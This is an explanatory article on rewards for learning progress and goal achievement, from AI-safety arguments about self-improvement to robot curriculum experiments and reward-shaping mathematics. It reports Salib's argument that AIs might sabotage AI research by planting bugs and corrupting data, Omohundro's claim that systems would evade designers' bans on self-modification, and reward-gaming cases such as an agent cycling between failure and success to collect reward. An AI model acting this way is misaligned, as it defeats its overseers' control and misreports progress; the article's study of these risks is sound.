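# Rewards for learning progress and goal achievement as built-in drives to self-improvement

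## The drive to improve oneself and rewards for getting better

Most machine-learning systems learn a task that a person has chosen for them, such as winning a game or labelling pictures. Researchers have also built systems that earn reward for getting better at whatever they are practising. For example, a robot may earn reward each time its errors shrink, and a language model may earn it for inventing problems that it can only just learn to solve. This approach is appealing because a system that finds useful practice for itself needs less guidance. It also matters to AI safety, the field that studies harm from AI systems and how to prevent it. According to an old argument in that field, almost any capable system with a goal has reason to improve its own abilities, because greater ability helps with nearly every goal. A drive to self-improvement can, on this view, arise without anyone building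 it, but a reward for getting better builds in something like it from the start.

### Self-improvement as a means

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, traces the idea of recursive self-improvement back at least to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* and a talk on it, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered a reason why such a machine would do so.

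In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The goal may be anything, and the running example is a robot that plays chess. Once such a robot is powerful enough, it can also change its own software and hardware. A faster search algorithm or a better way of learning would help in every later game, whereas a good move helps in only one, so Omohundro infers that the system will be strongly motivated to look for such improvements. But if a change subtly alters the robot's goals, the robot will act badly, judged by its current goals, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely, spell out their goals and deliberate before changing themselves.

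Omohundro also doubts that designers could stop systems from modifying themselves. A system that would gain from editing its code will try to work around a locked operating system. Designers might instead give it a revulsion against changing its own code, but it could then build a separate program to do the improved computation, or add a new layer on top of the old code and edit only that. The argument assumes that the system has a long-term goal, can foresee what a modification would do, and has some means of carrying it out. It does not apply to a chess program that can consider only its next move.

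In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) keeps the core of the idea and lists cases in which it fails. He separates terminal goals, which an agent has for their own sake (he calls them "final"), from instrumental goals, which it has because they help with something else. An instrumental goal, such as staying in existence, is convergent when it would help with a wide range of terminal goals in a wide range of situations. Omohundro calls these goals "drives". Bostrom finds the word misleading because filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, yet one would hardly say that they have a drive to do it.

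Cognitive enhancement is on Bostrom's list because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions. Its usefulness depends on an agent's goals and circumstances. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for its own intelligence, and the time and effort of learning may outweigh the benefits. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent may not even need to fix inconsistent beliefs if it never meets anyone who could exploit them. Bostrom is most confident that an agent will seek cognitive enhancement if it has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence, which would let it shape the whole future to its preferences. For other agents, his prediction is weaker than Omohundro's, since he expects them to want improvements only when the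 benefits outweigh the time and effort.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) models mathematically how often self-improvement helps an agent achieve its goals. The agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. At every choice it takes the branch with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the values it puts on the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To represent ignorance of what the agent wants, Tarsney draws those values at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other. A goal is convergent if a random agent tends to choose the branch that serves it. Tarsney proves that a random agent tends to choose one branch over another if it offers all the other's possibilities and more. Gaining information without giving anything up never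 removes a possibility, since the agent can ignore what it learns and act as before. Tarsney counts as information the kind of self-improvement that lets an agent draw more from evidence it already has. Cognitive improvement is therefore convergent, at least in the weak sense that a random agent is as likely to accept it as to decline it, provided the agent gives up nothing to get it.

Real improvements have drawbacks, and a choice that opens some possibilities usually closes others. Tarsney shows that the options in many such choices cannot be ranked. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise any single outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest with 1/6 each. An agent that is content with every outcome except one (value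 1 for three of them, 0 for the fourth) expects 1 from the first option and only 5/6 from the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option a random agent will probably take depends on which kind of agent is more common, and someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals cannot tell. More generally, Tarsney shows that no complete ranking of the situations an agent might face can represent a convergent goal.

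Predicting that an agent will make itself more capable therefore often leaves open which action it will take. It may have to choose between a skill that guards against its worst outcome and one that raises its chance of the best, or between practising and doing its task. Tarsney makes a large exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. This exception is close to Bostrom's special case. The proofs also assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Omohundro had argued that capable systems would come to do so as they rid themselves of exploitable mistakes, but Tarsney is sceptical of such arguments.

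### The improved successor as a threat

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to. He takes as given the standard case for fearing AI, which is that a highly capable system can have any goal, that aligning a system (making its goals match its maker's) is hard, and that most goals give a capable system reason to protect itself and seize resources. These premises hold for any maker, including an AI that builds a better AI. Salib uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

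Suppose an AI devoted to making paper clips designs a more capable AI. If the successor has a different goal, such as collecting steel, it may take the original apart for the metal. Even if it has a copy of the original's goal, it may value only the clips it makes itself, which would make the original a rival for materials. The original could try to avoid this by tying both systems to the same measure of success, or by retraining itself to become the successor. Salib argues that neither would work, because training does not reliably instil the goal it rewards. An AI rewarded for making paper clips may come to care about bending metal. Its successor, under the same measure, may find that casting is quicker and come to care about casting, which is worthless to the original. In one experiment Salib cites, a program learned to open locked chests in a virtual environment where keys were scarce.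 When the experimenters supplied twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest. To pass on its real goals, the original would first have to find them among billions of numerical parameters, the same problem human designers face.

Salib, writing on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, argued that a system that edits its own code can face the same difficulty, even if it remains the same system, because the edit may change its goals. It would then want to keep the new goals and would not change back.

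Salib argues that whether an AI acts on the danger of improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor. In two of the six possible orders, recognition comes first, and the AI waits until it has the other two abilities. In a third, it can improve itself first and recognises the risk next, so it improves for a while, stops, and resumes once it has solved alignment. In the other three, it solves alignment before it sees any danger, so it never has a reason to stop. Salib considers recognition, then improvement, then alignment to be by far the most likely order, because easier problems should usually be solved first. Most people can follow the argument that a smarter machine might turn on its maker, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If alignment turned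 out to be the easy part, that would be good news for humans, who could then solve it too. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

Not every improvement puts an AI's goals at risk. Salib grants that the risk is relatively low for an AI that only acquires faster hardware, though the work might involve something as conspicuous as a chip factory and the speed itself might shift the AI's priorities. The risk seems even lower in the example closest to Omohundro's own, a more efficient algorithm that returns the same answers sooner. This involves no retraining, and it is hard to see how it would make goals drift. Salib's objection is strong against an AI that retrains itself, but much weaker against one that only makes its code more efficient.

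A more damaging reply is that people may decide the matter, whatever the AI prefers. Conitzer describes AI companies as starting to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which each system designs a better one, and thinks AI already does enough of the steps to speed up the development of new models. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI to train a language model from scratch and then improve it. The AI trained a small model without further help, then tried many improvements, apparently with some success. This is a poor test of whether an AI would fear the model it builds, because the new model was far weaker than its maker and posed no threat. But it shows that people can assign AI development to an AI, and the plateau Salib predicts would require AIs to refuse such work or sabotage it. Salib does suggest that they might plant bugs and corrupt data to hold the research back.

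Salib's argument also excludes systems that are unaware of their own goals, though Salib warns that people might use such systems to improve AI. A learner rewarded for getting better can be one of these systems. The training procedure keeps changing it as experience comes in, without the deliberation that Omohundro expected, and the learner never decides whether to become its own successor.

### Improvement as an end

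Omohundro, Bostrom, Tarsney and Salib all treat improvement as a means, so an agent has reason to improve only as far as doing so serves its goal. A chess robot that already wins every game gains nothing from further study. Bostrom sees no general reason to expect an agent to seek useless forms of cognitive enhancement, as it might not value knowledge for its own sake. In the formal models he mentions, the value of information is the gain in expected utility from deciding with it instead of without it, so information that will never affect a decision has no value. But an agent that wants improvement as an end has reason to master even a useless skill, and to keep improving as long as there is something left to get better at.

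The usual way of building such an end into a machine is reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the reward that the agent can expect over time. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the quantity to maximise as

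J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, E stands for the average over everything that might happen under that policy, and γ is a discount factor above 0 and no greater than 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

A program's reward usually comes from its task, such as a point for winning a game. Belikov notes that learning from these rewards is highly effective when they are frequent. When they are rare, a beginner may never receive one and so has nothing to learn from. An intrinsic reward gives it something to learn from, using a number computed from the agent's own learning or behaviour. Belikov requires this computation to use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment.

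Some intrinsic rewards are for knowledge and others are for competence. For a robot arm beside a ball, a knowledge reward depends on how well the robot predicts what the ball will do. The robot may be rewarded for surprise, or for observations that make its predictions more accurate. A competence reward depends on what the robot can do with the ball, such as put it in a cup. The robot could predict precisely where the ball will roll and still be unable to catch it.

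Within each kind, it matters a great deal whether the reward tracks a level or a change. Suppose the robot gets the ball into the cup nine times in ten, and did so last week as well. Its competence, the success rate on that goal, is high, so a reward for competence stays high. Its learning progress, the recent change in competence or prediction accuracy, is zero, so a reward for progress is also zero until the robot turns to something it has yet to master. Other intrinsic rewards have little to do with getting better. Empowerment, which Belikov reviews, measures how far an agent's choice of action can determine what happens next. On a grid, a cell with four open neighbours has an empowerment of 2 bits, because four moves lead to four different places. An agent can collect this reward by staying in places where it has many options.

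### What to ask of a system that earns reward for improving

Rewards for learning progress and goal achievement might produce a drive to improve in two senses. The agent might end up with abilities that none of its tasks require, or it might act to gain such abilities, even when that takes effort or means giving up other rewards. A postman's legs grow strong from walking his round whether or not he cares about them, while a weightlifter goes to the gym to get stronger. Tests on unfamiliar tasks can show whether an agent has gained extra abilities, but not whether it seeks them, because an agent with a wide range of skills may have no tendency to look for more. Finding that out requires watching what the agent chooses when improvement competes with something else. Knowing the reward is not enough either, since a trained agent need not adopt its reward as a goal, as Salib's metal-bender illustrates.

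One question about any built-in drive to self-improvement is what quantity earns the reward. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot whose utility is the number in an internal register of games won. The robot can increase that number without playing chess. A measure of the learner's own progress is also an internal number, and its exact definition determines what counts as getting better.

Systems also differ in which part receives the reward for improvement. In some, it goes to the agent that acts. In others, it goes to a scheduler, a separate algorithm that picks the agent's next training task, and the agent is rewarded only for doing the task. An agent of the second kind may become very capable because its training tasks came in a good order, even though nothing in its own reward favours seeking out tasks that would improve it.

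A learner stops making progress on a skill once it has mastered it, so the total reward available depends on the goal space, the set of goals from which the agent or its trainer can choose. A small, fixed goal space allows only a small, fixed amount of improvement. If the system can invent new goals, the limit may instead be computing time or the system's inventiveness.

Finally, to assess abilities that go beyond the task, an observer needs to know which abilities the tasks required, which extra ones the agent has, and whether it did anything to acquire them.

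## Robots that choose their own goals by learning progress

### From better prediction to better control

Rewards for improvement began as rewards for better prediction. In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber built a system with a world model, which predicted what would happen next, and a controller, which chose the actions. The controller earned more reward when the model's predictions were more wrong, which drove it towards whatever the model could not yet predict. Belikov notes that an agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching a random signal, because its errors there never shrink. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described a controller that tries to bring about situations in which it has learned to expect to learn something. Its reward is the rate at which the model's predictions become more reliable. In a partly random artificial environment, this system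 could do better than earlier ones that gathered their experience by random search.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, applied the idea to robots. Children seem to find exploring rewarding in itself, and the researchers asked whether a machine could have a similar motive. Their robot predicted the consequences of its actions and received a reward proportional to the fall in its prediction errors. According to *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026), a review of such systems, it favoured actions that promised high progress but kept some randomness in its choices so that it could discover new ones. *The Playground Experiment*, by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, reports a trial of the same mechanism on a real robot. The robot concentrated on situations that were neither too predictable nor too unpredictable, and its activities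 grew more complex over time, although nobody had programmed their order.

Rewarding progress in prediction works rather badly for a robot with many joints, because many of its movements have the same effect. In an example from *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013), such a robot may learn ten ways to push a ball forward when it could have learned to push the ball in ten directions. Baranes and Oudeyer therefore had the robot choose among goals instead of movements. It picks an effect to produce, tries to produce it, and tracks whether it is getting better at doing so.

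If C(g) is the robot's competence on a goal g, its learning progress over the last k attempts is

LP(g) = C(g) now − C(g) k attempts ago

A robot that used to reach a goal in 2 attempts out of 10 and now reaches it in 5 has made progress of 0.3. Ideally, the robot would choose what to practise by how much it would gain from further practice. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) explain in *MAGELLAN* that most methods use past progress instead, because nobody can measure future gains in advance. Past progress fails as a substitute when the robot is just about to master a goal, because measured progress stays at zero until the first success. This is one reason all the systems described below pick some of their goals at random.

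### How SAGG-RIAC picks a goal

Baranes and Oudeyer called their algorithm SAGG-RIAC, for Self-Adaptive Goal Generation and Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. They tested it mainly on a simulated arm with 15 joints that moves in a plane. Each goal is a point for the tip of the arm to touch, and the goal space is the area where the algorithm can choose these points.

The algorithm picks a point, and the arm moves towards it in a straight line, in small steps, using records of how earlier changes in its joints moved the tip. If a step ends too far from where it should, the arm makes a batch of small random movements to collect more data on that neighbourhood. The attempt ends once the arm has moved one and a half times the distance it needed to cover.

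Next, the algorithm records the arm's competence on that attempt, Γ, which is the negative of its final distance from the point divided by its starting distance. An arm that reaches the point scores 0, one that gets halfway scores −0.5, and one that ends up further away scores −1.

The algorithm keeps these scores by region. At first the whole goal space is one region. For each region, it takes the most recent attempts, ζ of them, and compares the older half with the newer half:

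interest = | sum of Γ over the older half − sum of Γ over the newer half | / ζ

Suppose the window holds ten attempts. If the older five averaged −0.8 and the newer five −0.4, the sums are −4 and −2, and the region's interest is 0.2. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the difference, the robot also favors regions where its arm is getting worse, perhaps because a part has broken.

Once a region has collected 50 goals, the algorithm divides it in two. It tries several random cuts and keeps the one that best separates high interest from low, favoring cuts that leave plenty of goals on both sides. Over time, regions become small where interest varies and stay large elsewhere.

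The algorithm then picks the next goal in one of three ways. In about 70% of cases, it chooses a region, with more interesting regions more likely to be chosen, and takes a random point inside it. In about 20%, it takes a random point from the whole goal space. In the remaining 10%, it again chooses a region by interest, but sets a goal close to the one in that region where the arm has done worst.

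The arm was 50 units long, had no information about its reach, and could touch less than a ninth of the area from which it drew its goals. During one run of 30,000 small movements, it started with goals near its resting position and then, for a while, chose almost only points beyond its reach. The algorithm had so far divided the area only into coarse regions, and many that were mostly out of reach included a small reachable part. Their average scores therefore began high and fell, and the algorithm counted this change as progress. As it divided the regions more finely, scores in the unreachable ones settled at a constant low level. The interest value of those regions dropped to zero, and the arm spent most of the remaining time on points it could touch.

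Baranes and Oudeyer tested the arm on 100 reachable points that played no part in its exploration, and repeated each experiment 15 times. They compared SAGG-RIAC with random goals, random joint movements, and an older method that chose movements by progress in prediction. When nearly every goal was within reach, the two methods that chose goals beat the two that chose movements, and SAGG-RIAC beat random goals. When the goal space was about a hundred times larger than the reachable part, only SAGG-RIAC learned efficiently, while the arm with random goals spent most of its time on impossible points. In still larger spaces, SAGG-RIAC did worse than random joint movements. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a person still has to set at least rough limits on the goals.

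### Why mastered and hopeless goals drop out

*Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017) generalises this way of learning into a scheme of which SAGG-RIAC is one example. The learner chooses a goal, uses its experience so far to pick the behaviour likely to come closest to it, tries a variation of that behaviour, and observes the outcome. It then computes an intrinsic reward for that choice of goal, such as learning progress or novelty, and uses the reward to choose later goals.

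Every attempt also teaches the learner about goals it was not pursuing. A robot that tries to push an object to the right but pushes it to the left has still learned how to push it to the left. Because the scheme requires that the learner can score any past outcome against any goal, the robot can reuse this experience when pushing left becomes its goal. This matters most for hard goals, which a beginner may reach only while aiming at something else.

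Forestier and colleagues use five imaginary learning curves to illustrate the choice of goals. Each curve shows how competence at a problem changes with practice. Three rise at different speeds and level off near perfection. The fourth is flat because the learner's competence never changes. The fifth fluctuates without any trend because the problem is to predict a random outcome, such as the roll of a die. A learner that follows progress starts with the problem whose curve rises fastest, then shifts to the second fastest and later to the third as each curve levels off. It never has a reason to pick the flat problem.

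Progress is the slope of the competence curve, which is flat both when competence stays at 0 and when it has levelled off near 1, so the learner drops hopeless goals as well as mastered ones. The die is slightly different because luck makes the learner's recent scores a little better or worse than its earlier ones, and the estimated slope keeps fluctuating around a low value. The learner will go back to the die now and then but will not settle there, though it might if its reward were the size of its errors.

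### A robot with two joysticks

Forestier and colleagues tried the scheme on a real humanoid robot that could use one arm and had two joysticks in front of it. The right joystick steered a second, smaller robot, which could hit a tennis ball. The ball's speed changed the brightness of a light, and the ball made a sound when it touched the edge of its arena. To produce a sound, the learner had to use one tool to control another. It started with no information about any of this and no built-in notion of a tool.

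The engineers gave the robot 15 types of goal, one for each object in the scene. Each goal was a path for that object to follow during a five-second movement. Eight of the objects were distractors that the robot could not affect. Two of these moved at random, and the other six were fixed or out of reach. Each run of 5,000 attempts took about ten hours.

The team ran each of five methods three times, except for random movement, which it ran once. The robot that moved at random found many positions for its hand and little else. A robot that pursued only goals for the ball did no better, because it kept aiming at the ball before it could work a joystick. A robot that followed a fixed curriculum from the hand to the sound succeeded in some runs and failed in others, depending on whether it discovered each object in the time allotted to the one before. The other two methods chose the type of goal,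 one by learning progress and the other at random. They did much better than the rest, and only they discovered the light and the sound.

These last two explored about equally well. The robots that followed progress moved from easier objects to harder ones, as intended, but most of the benefit seems to have come from having many kinds of goal and reusing what they learned from each attempt. With three runs per method, a modest advantage for learning progress could have gone unnoticed. In the experiments with the simulated arm, following progress helped most when almost all the goals were impossible, whereas here roughly half of the goal types were impossible.

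### Going back to forgotten skills

In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) combined this approach with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network serves as the policy. A single network learned four skills for a simulated arm at a table with two cubes: reaching a point with its gripper, pushing a cube to a target, lifting a cube to a point in the air, and stacking one cube on the other. They sum up the arm's instructions as "do whatever you want, but be curious", in contrast to systems that must do whatever an engineer asks.

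In about a tenth of its episodes, the arm tests itself on a random skill. Its competence on skill i is its success rate over its most recent tests, and its learning progress LPᵢ is the difference between that rate and the rate over the same number of tests before them. With N skills, the probability of practising skill i is

pᵢ = ε/N + (1 − ε) · |LPᵢ| / Σⱼ |LPⱼ|

where ε is the share of choices left to chance. Suppose that there are four skills, that ε is 0.2, and that the arm has made progress of 0.3 on pushing, 0.1 on lifting and none on the other two. It then practises pushing 65% of the time, lifting 25%, and each of the others 5%. The same probabilities decide which skill the network studies when it goes back over stored experience. Progress affects only what the arm practises, since the network itself earns 0 when it meets the current goal and −1 when it does not.

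In the run that Colas and colleagues show in detail, the arm learned to control its gripper, then to push, then to lift and finally to stack. After about 80,000 episodes its success at lifting fell, although nothing in its surroundings had changed. Neural networks often lose an old skill while they train on new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Because the formula uses the absolute value of progress, the fall made the arm more likely to practise lifting, and it went back to doing so.

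A single run cannot show that the arm returned to lifting sooner than it would have by chance. Colas and colleagues could not produce forgetting on demand, so they tested recovery from a sensor fault instead. For this test, the arm learned to push the second cube rather than stack it. After 237,500 episodes, they shifted the cube's perceived position, and the arm's success rate at pushing it fell sharply. Arms that chose skills by progress regained 95% of their earlier overall performance in 43,000 episodes, 45% fewer than the 78,000 needed by arms that chose at random. The difference was statistically significant across ten runs of each method.

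They also added as many as seven impossible skills, such as pushing cubes that lay out of reach and moved at random. Following progress gave a larger advantage when there were more of these skills. However, the method responded slowly to change because it averages over past tests. The arm kept practising some skills after mastering them and was late to pick up others that had just become learnable.

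### From robot arms to language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses learning progress, but for agents with far more goals than these earlier robots had. Dividing a plane into regions works because nearby points are about equally hard to reach. Goals written in words have no such layout, and testing an agent on each of thousands of goals takes too long.

Gaven and colleagues trained a small language model (248 million parameters) to act in a text world where it could pick up objects, grow plants from seeds and water, and feed animals until they grew. They gave it 25,000 goals. Of these, 80% were impossible, usually because the scene lacked something the agent needed, and only 0.1% were of the hardest kind, which involved growing a carnivore. A second copy of the model learned to predict, from the wording of a goal, how likely the agent was to achieve it. Comparing this predictor's current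 predictions with those of an older version gives an estimate of the agent's progress on any goal, including goals it has never tried.

Over 500,000 episodes, this was the only method to reach a success rate of at least 90% on every kind of achievable goal without help from experts. A rival method learned faster, but people had sorted its goals into groups beforehand, with all the impossible ones in a separate group. On goals held back from training, the predictor's estimates of the agent's success rate were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. Gaven and colleagues warn against extending these results to real-world settings, because they used small models in a tightly controlled world.

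Researchers usually measure learning progress by comparing an agent's first attempt at a task before and after a period of training. But some agents are meant to adapt to a new task over several attempts. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), which trains such agents on goals they set themselves, suggests measuring progress after the agent has had time to adapt, but leaves this for future work.

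### Skills that nobody asked for

The robots learned skills that no later task used, because there were no later tasks. The clearest case is the left joystick in the tool-use experiment, which controlled nothing, so learning to move it gave the robot no direct way to move the ball or make a sound. It was still worth practising, because the robot bumped into the right joystick in about 5% of its attempts to move the left one, and almost never when its goals concerned only its own hand.

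Whether this counts as capability beyond the task depends on what the task was. The engineers had put the left joystick on the list of goals, so a robot that learned to move it was doing what they had set it up to do. The skill would be a useless extra to someone who cared only about the ball.

The experiments did not test for abilities beyond the task. Baranes and Oudeyer tested their arm on new points in the same plane. Colas and colleagues tested theirs on achievable goals they had defined. Forestier and colleagues wanted the robot to be ready for goals unknown to it during learning, but they measured how varied its outcomes were, by dividing each object's possible positions into cells and counting the cells reached. The unseen goals in the text world were of the same kinds as the familiar ones. To test for broader abilities, an experimenter would have to give a trained agent a task outside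 its goal space, such as having an arm that had learned to stack cubes open a drawer, and compare it with an agent trained on fewer goals.

There is even less evidence that the robots sought new abilities. They chose to practise where they were improving, but their designers had programmed that rule, and practice never competed with any other reward. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) makes the related point that methods of this kind can produce varied behaviour without a later task, but engineers still design the signal that defines progress.

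*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) considers an agent whose learning progress is limited by its senses, means of acting, memory or computing power. It proposes that such an agent should relieve whichever limit would most improve its future progress, provided the improvement is worth the resources it takes. Omohundro expected a chess robot to improve its hardware to win more games, whereas this agent would do so to keep learning. The robots in these experiments could not improve their own hardware, but under this proposal an arm 50 units long that had mastered every point within its reach would have a reason to make itself longer.

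## Rewarding progress compared with rewarding success

Suppose an agent attempts one goal once per round, and its success rate is 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 over the first five rounds and stays at 1.0. If each success brings a reward of 1, the agent receives an average total of 2.5 over those five rounds and 1 in every later round. After 100 rounds its average total is 97.5, of which 95 came after it stopped improving. If it is rewarded for each rise in its success rate instead, it receives 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, a total of 1.0, and nothing after that.

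Psychologists have tended not to distinguish progress from success. Self-determination theory, an influential account of human motivation, treats the need for competence as a single need. In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) match several distinct meanings of "competence" to formulas from reinforcement learning, and distinguish performing a task well from noticing that one's skills have grown.

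### Why progress adds up to competence

The total of 1.0 does not depend on the route. If C_t is the agent's competence after t rounds, its progress over T rounds is

(C₁ − C₀) + (C₂ − C₁) + … + (C_T − C_{T−1}) = C_T − C₀

Every value in between is added once and subtracted once, so only the last and the first remain. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. An agent that learned the skill in one leap would also earn 1.0, and so would one that slipped back to 0.3 halfway and recovered, as long as falls count as negative progress. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, use the same fact to show that maximizing final performance across a set of tasks is equivalent to maximizing learning progress along the way.

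Without discounting, only the end matters. An agent with a deadline at round 100 earns as much progress reward by learning in the last five rounds as in the first five. Discounting removes this indifference. The derivation that follows is worked out here, not taken from a published paper. Let C_t now stand for competence summed over all the agent's goals, assume that this sum is bounded, and let γ lie between 0 and 1. The discounted progress over an endless run is

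Σ γᵗ (C_{t+1} − C_t) = Σ γᵗ C_{t+1} − Σ γᵗ C_t

The last sum begins with C₀, and the rest of it is γ times the sum before it. Therefore

Σ γᵗ (C_{t+1} − C_t) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ C_{t+1} − C₀

The left side is the reward the agent gets for progress. The sum on the right is the reward it would get for standing competence, given every round for everything it can do, including what it isn't practising. The agent cannot change C₀, and 1 − γ is a positive constant, so two agents that plan over their whole future with the same γ, one rewarded for progress and the other for standing competence, will rank all courses of action in the same order. With γ at 0.9, the progress in the example is worth about 0.86, and the standing competence is worth exactly ten times as much, about 8.6.

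The identity implies that an agent rewarded for improvement does best to learn early, and that it loses reward for each skill it forgets. It therefore has no incentive to remain a beginner to save improvement for later.

### The link to reward shaping

When rewards from the task are rare, engineers often add extra reward for steps in the right direction. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as how close it is to the destination. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra

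F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The same policies are optimal with and without this addition, because the extra rewards again form a telescoping sum. Over an endless run with discounting, they add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and the agent's actions can't change this total. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other added reward may make a worse policy look best.

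In a lecture on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If they had used a potential-based reward, the agent would have lost about as much by riding away as it gained by riding back.

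Learning progress has almost this form, with competence as the potential and the learner's current state of training as the state. Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Teaching*, trained a teaching program that lost 1 point per step until its student reached a target performance. Adding the student's progress to this reward produced more effective teaching, and they point out that the addition is potential-based, so it should leave the best teaching policy unchanged. However, their formula leaves out γ. Putting it back splits progress into two parts:

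C_{t+1} − C_t = (γC_{t+1} − C_t) + (1 − γ)C_{t+1}

The part in the first bracket is a pure shaping term, so it does not affect which course of action is best. The remainder is a small reward for current competence, equal to 1% of that competence per round if γ is 0.99. In a system like the teaching program, which has another reward to pursue, this remainder may be too small to matter. In an agent rewarded only for progress, it alone determines which course of action is best.

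*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that in runs of limited length, reward shaping leaves a term that depends on the final state, which the agent can influence. For a learner rewarded for progress, this term is its final competence, so the skills it has at the end of the run carry extra weight.

### Where the two rewards come apart

In practice, success rewards usually depend on reaching the goal the agent is currently pursuing rather than on standing competence. Suppose the agent has mastered goal A and has not started on goal B, which it would learn along the curve in the example. Five rounds on A yield 5 and five rounds on B yield 2.5, after which B yields no more per round than A. If the agent is free to choose, it should stay with A permanently. A reward for standing competence would rise from 1 to 2 per round once the agent had learned B, and a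 reward for progress would give 1.0 in total for learning B and nothing for A.

Few learners plan over their whole future. Many return to the goal that has given the highest average reward. Such a learner could go badly wrong if it is rewarded for its current competence. Suppose it practises B for three rounds, which raises its total competence to 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, and then A for one round, which leaves the total at 1.8. Its average reward is 1.5 for B and 1.8 for A, so it goes back to A, although all its improvement came from B. If it is rewarded for progress instead, the averages are about 0.27 for B and 0 for A.

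Even a reward for progress can mislead a learner that does not look ahead. Pappalardo and colleagues give three conditions that together make it optimal to choose the task with the highest expected immediate progress. The tasks must be equally important, practising one must not immediately affect performance on the others, and practice must not change how much the learner can gain later. Most interesting skills violate the last condition. In a survival game, a player who learns to gather wood can then learn to make tools, but the progress reward for gathering wood does not include that later gain.

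Measuring progress causes further problems. Chance fluctuations in an agent's scores on a goal can send it to the wrong goal, even though the errors cancel in the telescoping sum, except those in the first and last scores. Losing old scores is a more serious problem. An agent may forget A while practising B, and may discard its earlier scores on A before returning to it. The sum then omits the fall in A, and relearning A counts as new progress. Pappalardo and colleagues' estimator avoids this by restoring the most recent old score when a goal has gone untested for a long time.

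### Counting losses as progress

The robots that choose their own goals mostly use the absolute value of progress, so that they return to skills they are losing. *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses it for the same reason. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue more generally that an agent that follows signed progress will avoid an activity at which it is getting worse. This is when the agent most needs to practise, because the task has changed or the agent is forgetting how to do it.

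Chartouny and colleagues argue that people behave more like agents that use the absolute value of progress. In one experiment they cite, about 5% of people's responses were exploratory while a task was stable. The share rose to 40% three or four trials after the task changed, then slowly fell back. In another, on mental arithmetic, absolute progress explained people's behaviour better than signed progress did. These results concern attention, and someone may look harder at a task that has begun to go wrong without finding the failure rewarding. The absolute value is much safer as a rule for directing practice than as a quantity to maximise.

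The trouble appears if an agent that can plan receives absolute progress as its reward. Let it forget a mastered goal completely and then learn it again:

| Reward for | While forgetting | While relearning | Total per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Positive progress only | 0 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| Absolute progress | +1.0 | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| New personal bests only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

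The agent can repeat the cycle forever without gaining any skill. It need not even forget anything, because competence is usually measured as a success rate, and the agent could fail every attempt in one round and succeed at every attempt in the next. Rewarding absolute progress would then give it 1.0 per round, as much as a reward for success, whereas learning a new goal along the example curve gives only 0.25 per round. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a similar fault in a soccer agent rewarded for contact with the ball, which might learn to touch the ball and move away repeatedly. Designers of rewards for progress within a task try to prevent this. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a robot's estimated progress should fall whenever it undoes part of the task, so that it gets no reward for doing so.

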